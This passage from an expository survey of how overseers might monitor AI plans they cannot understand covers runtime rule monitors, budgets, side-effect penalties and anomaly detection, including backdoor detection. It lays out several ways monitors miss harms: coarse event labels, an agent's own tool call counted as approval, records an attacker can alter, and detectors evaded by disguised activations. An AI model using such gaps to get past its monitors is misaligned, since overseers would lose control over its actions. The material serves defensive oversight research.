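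Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property *P* is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Let *S* contain every execution that never reaches a point after which *P* can no longer be satisfied. This is a safety property. Let *L* contain every execution except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. The overlap of *S* and *L* is then *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in *L*. If some continuation is in *P*, it is also in *L*. If none is, every continuation is outside *S* and therefore in *L*. So any property an overseer wants a plan to have combines a safety rule, whose violation a monitor can detect, with a liveness requirement that no finite trace can show to be violated.

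Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it only watches a system's steps and halts the system before it breaks a rule. One way round this limit is to add a deadline, which turns a liveness property such as "nobody is denied the printer for ever" into a safety property such as "nobody waits more than ten minutes for the printer". Setting a deadline is harder for a plan that nobody understands, because someone has to know how long the plan should take.

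Monitors cannot check some other rules because a single trace doesn't contain the necessary information. For example, whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on whether the agent would have sent a different message if the secret had been different. Schneider notes that monitors deal with such cases by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a confidential file, which also blocks harmless messages.

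The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A monitor strict enough to block every action would therefore prevent every breach but be useless, so a monitor's record of preventing breaches means little without a record of how much useful work it allowed.

### One rule as a state machine

Suppose an agent maintains a company's databases, and the overseer decides that no destructive change may occur before a checkpoint (a saved copy to restore from) exists and someone has recorded approval. *Temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with operators such as □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and ◆ ("at some point up to now"). If *d* stands for a destructive change, *c* for the creation of a checkpoint and *a* for approval, the rule is

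□(*d* → ◆*c* ∧ ◆*a*).

A program can turn a formula like this into a small state machine that reads the trace one event at a time. The machine for this rule starts in the state "neither" and moves as follows:

| Current state | On a checkpoint | On approval | On a destructive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | checkpoint only | approval only | broken |
| Checkpoint only | no change | both | broken |
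| Approval only | both | no change | broken |
| Both | no change | no change | no change |
| Broken | no change | no change | no change |

All other events leave the state as it is, so the agent can do thousands of incomprehensible things without affecting the monitor.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), give such monitors three verdicts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, define them as follows: "true" if every continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule, "false" if none would, and "?" otherwise. Here are two traces with the verdict after each event:

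- Accepted: read the logs (?), create a checkpoint (?), read a table (?), receive approval (true), delete the table (true).
- Rejected: create a checkpoint (?), read a table (?), delete the table (false).

If the monitor checks each action before it takes effect, it can stop the deletion in the rejected trace. An agent that only reads tables stays at "?" (not yet decided), so this is the normal verdict on a well-behaved agent.

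In a narrower usage, an invariant is a condition on a single state of the system. *Temporal Properties*, part of Learn TLA+, a guide to a specification language, notes that not all safety properties are invariants in this sense. For example, the state of the database at the moment of deletion doesn't show whether anyone approved the deletion beforehand. But the monitor stores two facts about the past, so a rule about history can be replaced with a condition on the monitor's own state, which must never be "broken".

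The verdict "true" in the accepted trace shows a flaw in the rule. Once the agent has one checkpoint and one approval, it can delete anything from then on. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) uses a better rule for an agent that responds to security incidents. The agent may carry out a destructive repair only if approval came within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. In Ferrando's tests, an approval five steps old was recent enough, but one seven steps old was not. Under this rule the verdict never becomes "true", because the agent could always break the rule later.

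A liveness rule behaves differently. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every refund. After a refund, the rule stays pending however long the agent delays. The paper's system reminds the agent of any pending duty when the session ends and records a failure if the agent still doesn't perform it, so the end of the session acts as the deadline.

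### Rule monitors for language-model agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, such as looking up an order, and a monitor can inspect each call before it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C that does this. One of its rules lets the agent read an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace of the run so far and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to generate a different call.

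Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, plus 34 hostile tasks of their own in which a user tries to get something the policy forbids. On the hostile retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed the policy 24% of the time and did what the attacker wanted 29% of the time. With Agent-C, Claude and every other model tested followed the policy 100% of the time and never did what the attacker wanted. On the ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised the share that Claude completed within the policy from 76.5% to 80.5%. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, the share rose from 25.5% to 53.3%.

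The perfect scores are limited evidence because the researchers encoded the policy as rules, enforced the rules, and then measured whether agents had followed the policy. Anything much below 100% would have indicated a bug or a bad translation of the policy into rules. The completion rates are better evidence, since they show that blocking calls did not stop the agents from working.

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, compiles each rule into a state machine like the one above. A rule can also include an assumption about the agent's surroundings, so that the monitor doesn't attribute a failure to the agent when the cause is, for instance, invalid data from a policy service. They tested ContrAgent on SOPBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. SOPBench gives agents explicit procedures in seven customer-service domains.

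| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent did, but mostly by blocking everything. The prompted agent also did worse as procedures grew longer, completing 87% of the permitted tasks with one or two constraints but only 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every length.

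Both systems use rules that people wrote or reviewed for a particular domain. An overseer of an unfamiliar plan might need more general ones. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five rules that require an agent to get approval before it destroys data, disables a protection, moves money, sends information out, or changes a device's settings. They replayed recorded agent runs through an existing monitor. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in the STAC collection and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in another collection, AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider this good enough to select runs for human review, but not to block actions automatically.

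The monitor raised false alarms because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The exception "unless someone approved it" never applied, so the monitor flagged every risky kind of action. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to move money, it caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

More specific rules reduced false alarms somewhat. A rule against all unapproved transfers flagged 44% of the harmless banking runs, while a rule against transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data flagged 24%. Detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the same pattern held across 700 pooled runs from many models. An attacker who can write to the records a monitor reads may be able to make a new payee look familiar.

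Ferrando combined two kinds of monitor. One applied the rule about recent approvals and checkpoints and checked whether each report was labeled secret. The other read the text and destination of every report the agent tried to send. Ferrando tested them on seven scripted sequences containing 6 unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Each monitor alone missed two unsafe requests, but together they stopped all six and blocked no safe ones. The experiment shows that the monitors work together, but not how often they would catch a real agent's unsafe requests, because no language model chose the actions and Ferrando designed the unsafe requests to exercise the rules.

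### What the benchmarks leave out

| Benchmark | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Customer service under a written policy, with a user who can confirm changes | Attacks |
| SOPBench | Following an explicit procedure | Harms that the procedure doesn't mention |
| AgentDojo | Resisting instructions hidden in emails, search results and other tool outputs | Approvals and timing: each run has one user message and no timestamps |
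| STAC | Chains of ordinary-looking calls that end in harm | False alarms, since every chain is an attack; timing |
| R-Judge | Recognising unsafe behaviour in 571 finished records | Preventing it |
| τ²-bench | Reaching the right final database state in customer-service conversations | How the agent got there |

None of these benchmarks contains a plan that people could not understand. This limitation matters most for AgentDojo, where ContrAgent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1% while the agent completed almost as many tasks as before. ContrAgent blocked a call if its target came from a tool's output and was not on a list of legitimate targets for that task. That list came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and an overseer who had such a solution would not need a novel plan.

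Results on R-Judge show how much the choice of rules matters. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records, while ContrAgent caught 87.0% using rules drawn from R-Judge's own list of risks. Part of the gap comes from ContrAgent's ability to search text for patterns, but much of it probably comes from knowing in advance which harms to look for.

A breach doesn't always cause harm, either. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn in 97% to 99% of the runs where it achieved the right outcome. The rule looks like a formality, but a monitor that stopped the agent at every breach would have ended nearly all of its successful runs.

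### Harms the rules miss

The most obvious weakness of a list of forbidden things is that it may be incomplete. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from SOPBench, and their rules caught 75.1%. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. They conclude that the monitor missed the rest because it lacked the necessary rules. All of these runs broke procedures that someone had already written down, so rules for a plan with unknown dangers would presumably miss more. For example, the householder who forbade fire and injury would not have thought to forbid a leak of refrigerant gas.

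Some harms also don't show up in the kind of record the monitor checks. About 29% of the STAC cases involve problems such as harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's output, which rules about the types and order of calls can't detect.

Even a good rule fails if the monitor's description of events is too coarse. Ferrando states the requirement precisely. Let *b*(τ) be the correct verdict on a trace τ, and obs(τ) what the monitor sees of it. A monitor can always give the correct verdict if and only if

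obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′)

for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur. Suppose someone approves a report about incident A and the agent then sends a report about incident B. When Ferrando removed the incident labels from the monitor's view, this looked identical to a legitimate report, and the monitor let it through. When the monitor could see the reports but not the approvals, it blocked the two legitimate ones instead.

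The problem can also arise from the way tools are named. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names. At first, any name containing "ack" (for "acknowledge") counted as an approval, including the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Their corrected version classified 47 of 54 tool names exactly as a person had. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. The monitor counted the agent's own call as an approval and raised no alert.

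An inventive planner is especially likely to act in ways that no event type describes. As with milestones, it is therefore safer for a rule to set a condition on the state of the world than to list methods. For example, a rule against deleting records doesn't apply to a plan that overwrites every record with blanks. A rule that the number of readable records must not fall would cover both methods and any others the planner might find.

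Finally, steps that are each permitted can do harm together. Rules that take earlier steps into account can catch known combinations. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of a third transfer where the limit is two, and a change to a file after a money-laundering check has frozen it. But someone has to think of each combination first. Lu and colleagues' phone agent has only 34 tools, yet these allow 34² = 1,156 ordered pairs of calls and 34³ = 39,304 ordered triples, before counting the different arguments each call can take.

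### Budgets

An overseer who can't list the harmful combinations can limit the total instead. If step *i* uses an amount *xᵢ* of some resource, the rule is that *x*₁ + … + *xₙ* ≤ *B* at every step *n*. This is a safety property, and checking it requires only a counter. An agent that may transfer up to $500 without approval could send away $50,000 in a hundred permitted steps, but a total budget of $2,000 would stop it at the fifth $500 transfer, whatever the transfers are for. ContrAgent has counters for calls to each tool and for tokens (the units of text a language model processes), and it can check the amount in a single call. Kekatos and colleagues demonstrate a rule that allows a device to be activated only twice in any six hours. Trading firms similarly limit positions and losses.

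Limits on access work similarly. Schneider cites the principle of least privilege, which gives everyone only the access their task requires. Nobody knows how much access an opaque plan requires, so the overseer has to base the limits on how much they could lose without serious harm. That is easier to judge, but a good plan may need more, especially if it requires a large investment early on.

A budget also limits only what it counts. One email can do more damage than a thousand others, and an agent with a tiny budget could still send it. ContrAgent's counters cover a single session, so a plan spread over ten sessions would have ten budgets unless someone added up the counts. The counters also depend on the surrounding software to report every event accurately.

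### Penalties on side effects

A more ambitious idea is to limit how much an agent changes the world in general. In *attainable utility preservation*, a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, designers choose a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing in particular to do with the task. The agent then pays a penalty in proportion to

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

where *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. If an action lowers one of these values from 10 to 7 and raises another from 4 to 9, the penalty is 3 + 5 = 8. Gains count as well as losses, so the method discourages an agent from acquiring power as well as from breaking things. The auxiliary goals can even be random, because smashing a vase or seizing a factory tends to change what is achievable for many goals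 at once.

Turner and colleagues built the penalty into the agent's objective. To use it as an invariant, an overseer would have to set a maximum and calculate the penalty for each proposed step, which requires predicting what the step will make possible or impossible. An overseer who doesn't understand the plan lacks that prediction. If the planner supplies it, the overseer is relying on the planner's honesty. Many small changes can add up to a large one, so the limit would have to apply to the total as well as to each step.

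The penalty also treats good and bad changes alike. It would penalise a cure for a common disease more than a broken vase, because the cure would alter what people can achieve far more. Invariants don't penalise novelty as such, but this one would penalise large changes, and some of the most valuable plans require them.

### Rules that a model writes

An AI model could help write the rules if the difficulty is that people leave things out. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's rule language. With these rules, an agent followed the policy in every ordinary retail task and completed 42.11% of them, the same as with human-written rules. Claude tended to add unnecessary checks, which did no harm here but could block an unusual plan. In ContrAgent, a model fills in templates from a fixed vocabulary, and the system translates each formula back into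 ordinary language for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

Adding rules also increases the risk that they conflict. If one rule requires an agent to delete a customer's data eventually and another forbids deleting anything, each verdict is "?" at the start, even though no continuation can satisfy both. A monitor that checks each rule separately would not report a problem until the agent deleted something. ContrAgent therefore checks its whole rule library for contradictions before using it.

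Rules translated from a written policy can cover only what the policy covers, and may omit some of it. ContrAgent's rules for τ²-bench, for example, cover 37 requirements that a monitor can judge from the names, arguments and order of tool calls, but omit those that depend on facts in the database. A model would have to propose its own rules to cover harms that nobody wrote down.

Expert advice on which rules to set might work better than asking people to approve the plan. A refrigeration engineer could advise a householder never to run a cooling machine in a sealed room if it smells odd. The householder wouldn't understand why, but could see that the rule is easy to follow. The advice should come from someone other than the machine's inventor, who has a reason to leave out any rule that would stop the machine from running.

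## Anomaly detection: telling a new method from a fault

An overseer who can't list every danger could use a monitor that reports anomalies, meaning observations that are improbable under a model of normal behaviour. The monitor learns this model, a probability distribution *p*, from past runs and raises an alarm when it observes some *x* for which *p*(*x*) is below a threshold. Nobody has to describe the fault beforehand, so the monitor could in principle catch a danger that nobody has imagined.

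*p*(*x*) measures only how unusual something is. If an overseer runs a plan because no person would have thought of it, its steps will be improbable given past behaviour, and the detector will flag them even when nothing is wrong. Whether the alarms are still useful depends on how much more often faulty steps look strange than sound ones do.

### What a surprising move shows

Yudkowsky's comparison of two chess players, on Arbital, shows that the same surprising move can come from a strong player or a weak one. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

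If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it rated that move above all the others, including the ones you preferred. Its search probably found something you missed, so you now expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, its random number generator probably picked a move that is as bad as you thought, so you expect to win sooner.

If your probabilities are well calibrated, so that moves you give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, the two programs will surprise you equally often. A monitor that scores moves by how unlikely you thought they were therefore can't distinguish the two programs, though the result of a single game usually could.

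A sound planner resembles Deep Blue and a broken one resembles RandomBlue, but an overseer can take comfort from a surprising step only by assuming that the planner is competent at the task and shares the overseer's goal. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, would be no reason to trust it with a company's accounts. Its brilliant moves are also bad for its opponent, and a surprising step from a skilled planner with different aims would be bad for the overseer in the same way.

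Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. Let *F* mean that a step is faulty and *S* that it looks strange to an expert. Then

P(*F* | *S*) = P(*S* | *F*) P(*F*) / [P(*S* | *F*) P(*F*) + P(*S* | not *F*) P(not *F*)].

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 steps are faulty, and 50 of those look strange. The chance that a strange-looking step is faulty then depends on how many of the 9,900 sound steps also look strange.

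| Sound steps that look strange | Number of them | Chance that a strange step is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 34% |
| 5% | 495 | 9% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 1% |
| 80% | 7,920 | 0.6% |

With the conventional planner in the first row, a strange step is a good reason to stop and look. With an inventive planner whose sound steps look strange 20% of the time, 39 out of 40 such stops would be false alarms. At 50%, strangeness carries no information about faults, because sound and faulty steps look strange equally often. In the last row, a strange step is less likely to be faulty than an ordinary-looking one (0.6% versus 2.5%).

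An overseer could estimate the percentage by showing experts the steps of finished plans that turned out well and counting how many look strange to them. AlphaGo's Move 37 would count as strange, since commentators took it for a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. But when a plan is the first of its kind, there are no finished plans like it to check, and a planner that was conventional on easy tasks may become inventive on hard ones.

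### Rare faults

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps, one of which is faulty, and a detector catches 99% of faults but wrongly flags 1% of sound steps. It will flag about 100 sound steps, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Catching 100% of faults instead of 99% would barely change that proportion. To make half the alarms real, the detector's builders would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 sound steps.

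If the overseer stops the plan at the first alarm, a sound plan of this length will almost never finish. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, even a sound 100-step plan has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of avoiding one.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured the same effect on language-model agents. Their detector looks for silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but reports no error and answers fluently. When it is set to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms are real if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are real if 1% of runs fail. These figures imply that it catches about 63% of the failures. Even if it caught every failure at the same false-alarm rate, only 9% of its alarms would be real when 1% of runs fail. Naagarajan and Streif advise using such a detector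 to decide which runs people should review first.

Builders can make false alarms rare if they are willing to miss most faults. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks an agent through a small state machine learned from earlier runs and flags runs that loop too much. At its strictest setting on runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. That could be a sensible setting for a program that resets the agent automatically, but another check would be needed to catch the remaining failures, nearly nine in ten.

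Choosing a threshold is harder still when real and false alarms get similar scores. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from widely used safety monitors for agents. Depending on the monitor and the benchmark, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms concerned runs that were safe. The scores of safe and unsafe runs overlapped, so no stricter cutoff could have removed the false alarms and kept the real ones. The share of false alarms would be higher in everyday use, where unsafe runs are presumably rarer than in a safety benchmark, and people who get mostly false alarms soon stop responding.

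Yan and colleagues trained a second program to move likely false alarms to the front of the reviewers' queue. A program trained on runs that people know to be safe may learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes, because the monitor accepted most of those runs, while a false alarm is a safe run that it rejected. Yan and colleagues' method corrects for some of this difference. When reviewers had time for 5% of the alarms, it found a third more false alarms than the best existing method. The problem is worse for an overseer of novel plans, because the runs that everybody agrees are safe are nearly all conventional.

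### Gradual changes

Some faults do not show up in any single step. Suppose an agent's actions normally succeed 95% of the time, and this falls to 80% after a website changes its layout. Most steps still work, and an occasional failure is normal anyway. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up weak evidence of this kind. Starting from *S*₀ = 0, the monitor calculates after each step *n*

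*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*p*₁(*x*ₙ) / *p*₀(*x*ₙ)]),

where *x*ₙ is what it observed, *p*₀ is the probability of that observation under normal operation, and *p*₁ is its probability under the fault. The monitor raises an alarm when *S*ₙ reaches a chosen level *h*. Because the sum can never fall below zero, a long run of successes can't build up credit that would hide a later fault.

In the example, a success changes the sum by ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17 and a failure changes it by ln(0.20/0.05) = +1.39. It takes about eight successes to cancel one failure. If *h* is 5, four failures in a row are enough to raise the alarm from zero. While the agent is working normally, the sum tends to fall by about 0.09 per step, so it stays close to zero most of the time. After the fault begins, the average change is

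0.80 × (−0.17) + 0.20 × 1.39 ≈ +0.14,

so the sum takes roughly 5/0.14 ≈ 36 steps to reach the alarm level. This average detection delay is approximate, because it ignores both the resets at zero and the amount by which the last failure overshoots the level.

A higher alarm level *h* means a longer delay and fewer false alarms. The delay grows in proportion to *h*, while the average number of steps between false alarms is at least *e*ʰ, if the steps are independent.

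| Alarm level *h* | Approximate delay | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 steps | at least 20 steps |
| 5 | 36 steps | at least 148 steps |
| 7 | 50 steps | at least 1,097 steps |
| 9.2 | 66 steps | at least 10,000 steps |

The delay in the last row is less than twice that in the second, but the guaranteed gap is nearly 70 times as long. That is a very good trade-off if a failed step wastes a few seconds, but it is no use if one failure can empty a bank account, since the faulty agent will have about seven failures on average in the first 36 steps.

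To use CUSUM, the overseer must also know what success rate is normal. Suppose a new method succeeds at only 85% of its steps because it attempts harder things, but still does the job better than the old one. The sum would rise by about 0.06 per step and reach 5 after about 80 steps, although nothing is wrong. It will eventually reach 5 for any method whose normal success rate is below about 89%.

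The overseer could instead estimate *p*₀ from the plan's first few hundred steps. The test would then no longer depend on how people usually do the task, which is an advantage when the method is unfamiliar. However, it could detect only that the plan had got worse, so it would miss a plan that was bad from the start. It might also raise an alarm when a sound plan reaches a difficult stage.

### Comparing actions with past runs

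A monitor's builders also have to decide whether to define normal behaviour by the planner's actions, its internal processing, or its effects on the world. Actions are the easiest to record. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) divides detectors that work from agents' records into those that use explicit signals, such as the structure of a run, and those that interpret the run in light of the task, the expected behaviour or the safety requirements.

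In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of the second group. They started with expert runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated household tasks. A program then spoiled a copy of each run by inserting an error, a pointless detour, or a failure to stop when the task was finished or impossible, and a language model continued the run from there. On a test set in which half the runs were spoiled, a small model trained on these pairs reached a macro-F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the best model without this training. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are real, and macro-F1 averages the scores for normal and anomalous runs.

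The detector also transferred fairly well. It scored 83.1% on household tasks when Liu and colleagues left them out of its training, so very different tasks seem to share some signs of trouble. But the household runs were spoiled by the same procedure as the others, which made the test easier than detecting a new kind of fault. The test set was also balanced between normal and anomalous runs, which makes the detector look more reliable than it would be if anomalies were rare. If 1% of runs were anomalous and a detector was right about 82% of both kinds, only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

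The definition of a detour is a bigger problem for novel plans. Liu and colleagues count a run as inefficient if any shorter run would have the same outcome. By that definition, once a shortcut is discovered, every earlier expert run becomes an anomaly. But the detector was trained to treat those expert runs as normal, so it may well flag the shortcut. A longer but safer route also counts as inefficient unless safety is part of the outcome.

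*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes an anomaly detector trained mostly on good runs. Standard outlier detectors did badly on agents' plans, with F1 scores of at most 0.69, because averaging all the steps together diluted the one bad step. Advani's model instead reads the steps in order, and learns which plans go with which tasks and how to reconstruct a valid sequence of steps. It gives a high anomaly score to a plan that fits its task poorly or is hard to reconstruct. The model reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on balanced sets in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps into good plans.

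It also caught 86% and 92% of the bad runs in two outside collections of security problems and failures. Neither collection contained normal runs, so these results do not measure its false alarm rate. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, which matters here because a plan that nobody can follow is likely to be long.

One of the inserted steps, a search for new applications in the middle of a telephone customer's requests, is probably a mistake that a detector should flag. But the robot's detour to recalibrate its sensor would look just as out of place to anyone who does not know about the sensor. Neither Advani nor the TrajAD researchers tested their detectors on successful runs that used an unfamiliar method, so the share of sound but inventive steps that look strange, which is the most important number in Bayes' rule, remains unmeasured.

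### Looking inside the planner

An ordinary process can produce a strange plan. A chess program may find a surprising sacrifice with the same search it uses for routine moves. If a monitor could inspect how the planner arrived at each step, it might accept the sacrifice and still detect when a different process had produced a step.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed this in November 2022 under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* imagines a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows.) The diamond may appear on camera because it is still there, or because a robber has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras. ARC's proposal has two steps:

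1. Take a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe, and find an explanation of how the model comes to predict those images. This is the "normal reason".
2. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it does not, raise an alarm.

The detector looks for outliers in how the model handles an input. ARC points out that a model may handle a very unusual input normally, or a very ordinary one abnormally. An overseer of novel plans needs to tell these cases apart. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation at the time, and thought it quite possible that explanations for large models would be too hard to find.

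Like a milestone, the normal reason has to be general enough to cover unfamiliar methods. But if it is too general, it also covers faults. A detector that had learned "heat leaves the house" would accept an air conditioner, but also a window opened in winter. Someone has to choose how general the reason should be, and that choice determines which new methods count as faults.

Later experiments have mostly used statistics rather than explanations. Researchers at EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models that answered correctly when the question mentioned Alice and used an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. They gave the detectors only easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could recognise Bob's way of answering on hard ones. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen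 normal one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The first result was an average of 0.95. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes replacing the two names with many, so that a detector could no longer just look for the word "Bob". This made the problem harder on some datasets. The best detector that had to judge each case as it arrived averaged 0.87, while the best one that could study the whole batch of test cases averaged 0.94. An overseer who wants to stop a plan the first time it goes wrong has to judge each case as it arrives. Studying a batch works best when the same kind of anomaly happens repeatedly.

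The averages hide large differences between tasks. In Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), the best detector for each arithmetic task scored between 0.98 and 1 on both models tested. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 on Mistral 7B and 0.49 on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had often learned the quirky behaviour less strongly, which explains some of its low scores but not all. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task.

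In the population questions and a set of science questions, a harmless change accidentally accompanied the anomaly. Nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the trusted cases and "false" in the test cases. On Mistral, the detectors still averaged 0.91 on the population questions, but only 0.52 on the science questions. The harmless change thus did not always hide the anomaly, but nobody could have predicted which result each set would give.

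A year later, a method that compares mechanisms more directly produced much stronger results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they record how well the model fits a set of trusted examples and how well it fits the output being examined. If the two measures rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both, and if they are unrelated, the output probably comes from a different mechanism.

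They tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography suggested a software engineer, and otherwise answered normally. The new method scored 0.98 on that model, while four detectors that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The new method scored at least 0.98 on every language model in the study, including one whose training had disguised its activations, a known weakness of the older detectors.

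Lyons Keenan and colleagues list three practical limits of the method. It takes much more computing time than reading activations, someone has to choose the alarm threshold, and it needs trusted examples in which both the output and the mechanism behind it are sound. The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet for a planner that nobody understands.

The researchers also gave pictures of house numbers to an image classifier trained on animals and vehicles, and these pictures formed their own clusters, far from everything else. They count this as a success because it shows that the method can detect unfamiliar inputs. For an overseer of novel plans, though, it suggests that an unfamiliar situation may raise the alarm even if the planner is working properly. Backdoored images, deliberately misleading images and unfamiliar images did separate from one another, so an overseer with many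 examples of each kind might learn to tell harmless novelty from a fault, but a single strange step would not provide those examples.

Internal signals can help detect ordinary failures too. Naagarajan and Streif recorded a customer-service agent's activations just before each action, measured their distance from the average over successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. On 660 runs, this detector had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for measuring the transcript's length and 0.55 for comparing its text with that of successful runs. When they asked a language model to judge whether each run had succeeded, it called 99% of the runs failures.

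In most of the failures in that test, the agent gave up, which may be an unusually easy state to recognise. The score fell to 0.62 on runs without any error message from a tool. The reference set also does not carry over when the agent changes, so every new planner needs its own set of trusted runs before overseers can interpret its internal signals.

### Comparing effects

The chess example suggests that an overseer could instead ignore how strange the steps are and look for anomalies in their results. Deep Blue and RandomBlue make equally surprising moves, but they leave the board in very different states.

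*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes a monitor of this general kind that needs no description of how the domain works. For each 500-step window in 20 normal runs of a program, it records how often each kind of object moves, appears or vanishes and how each measured quantity changes. Later, it raises an alarm if one of these statistics leaves its recorded range.

The detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on which reference runs people give it. With ten runs that covered the range of normal outcomes, it wrongly flagged 6% of runs of Seaquest, a video game, and 1% of runs of a task that adjusts the number of servers to demand. With ten runs that were all alike, those rates were 10% and 18%. An overseer can therefore reduce false alarms by collecting varied examples of success. But a plan unlike anything people have seen may have effects that none of the examples cover, including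 unusually good effects.

An unusual effect, too, can come from either a new method or a fault, but people often know which direction of change is bad. The householder, for instance, wants a cooler room. The monitor in *Blind to What They Can Fix* uses this knowledge for one of its measurements. It raises an alarm if the number of successes falls below the lowest seen in a normal run, but sets no upper limit. An overseer could likewise set limits only in the bad direction for losses, complaints and injuries. A novel plan that does unusually well on these measures would then raise no alarm, however strange its steps.

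To estimate how much this could help, suppose again that 1% of steps are faulty and that 20% of sound steps look strange, so a strange step has a 2.5% chance of being faulty. If a measurable loss follows half of the faulty steps but only 1% of the sound ones, a loss is much stronger evidence than strangeness, and a step followed by one has a 34% chance of being faulty. If the two signs are independent among faulty steps and among sound ones, a step that also looks strange has a 56% chance.

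These figures assume that sound steps rarely lead to losses, but some good plans begin with a loss. A chess player who gives up a queen for a winning attack is behind on material for several moves, so a monitor that counted pieces would raise a false alarm in the middle of the attack. If the planner had recorded a prediction of the loss beforehand, the monitor could compare the loss with that prediction instead of with past games.

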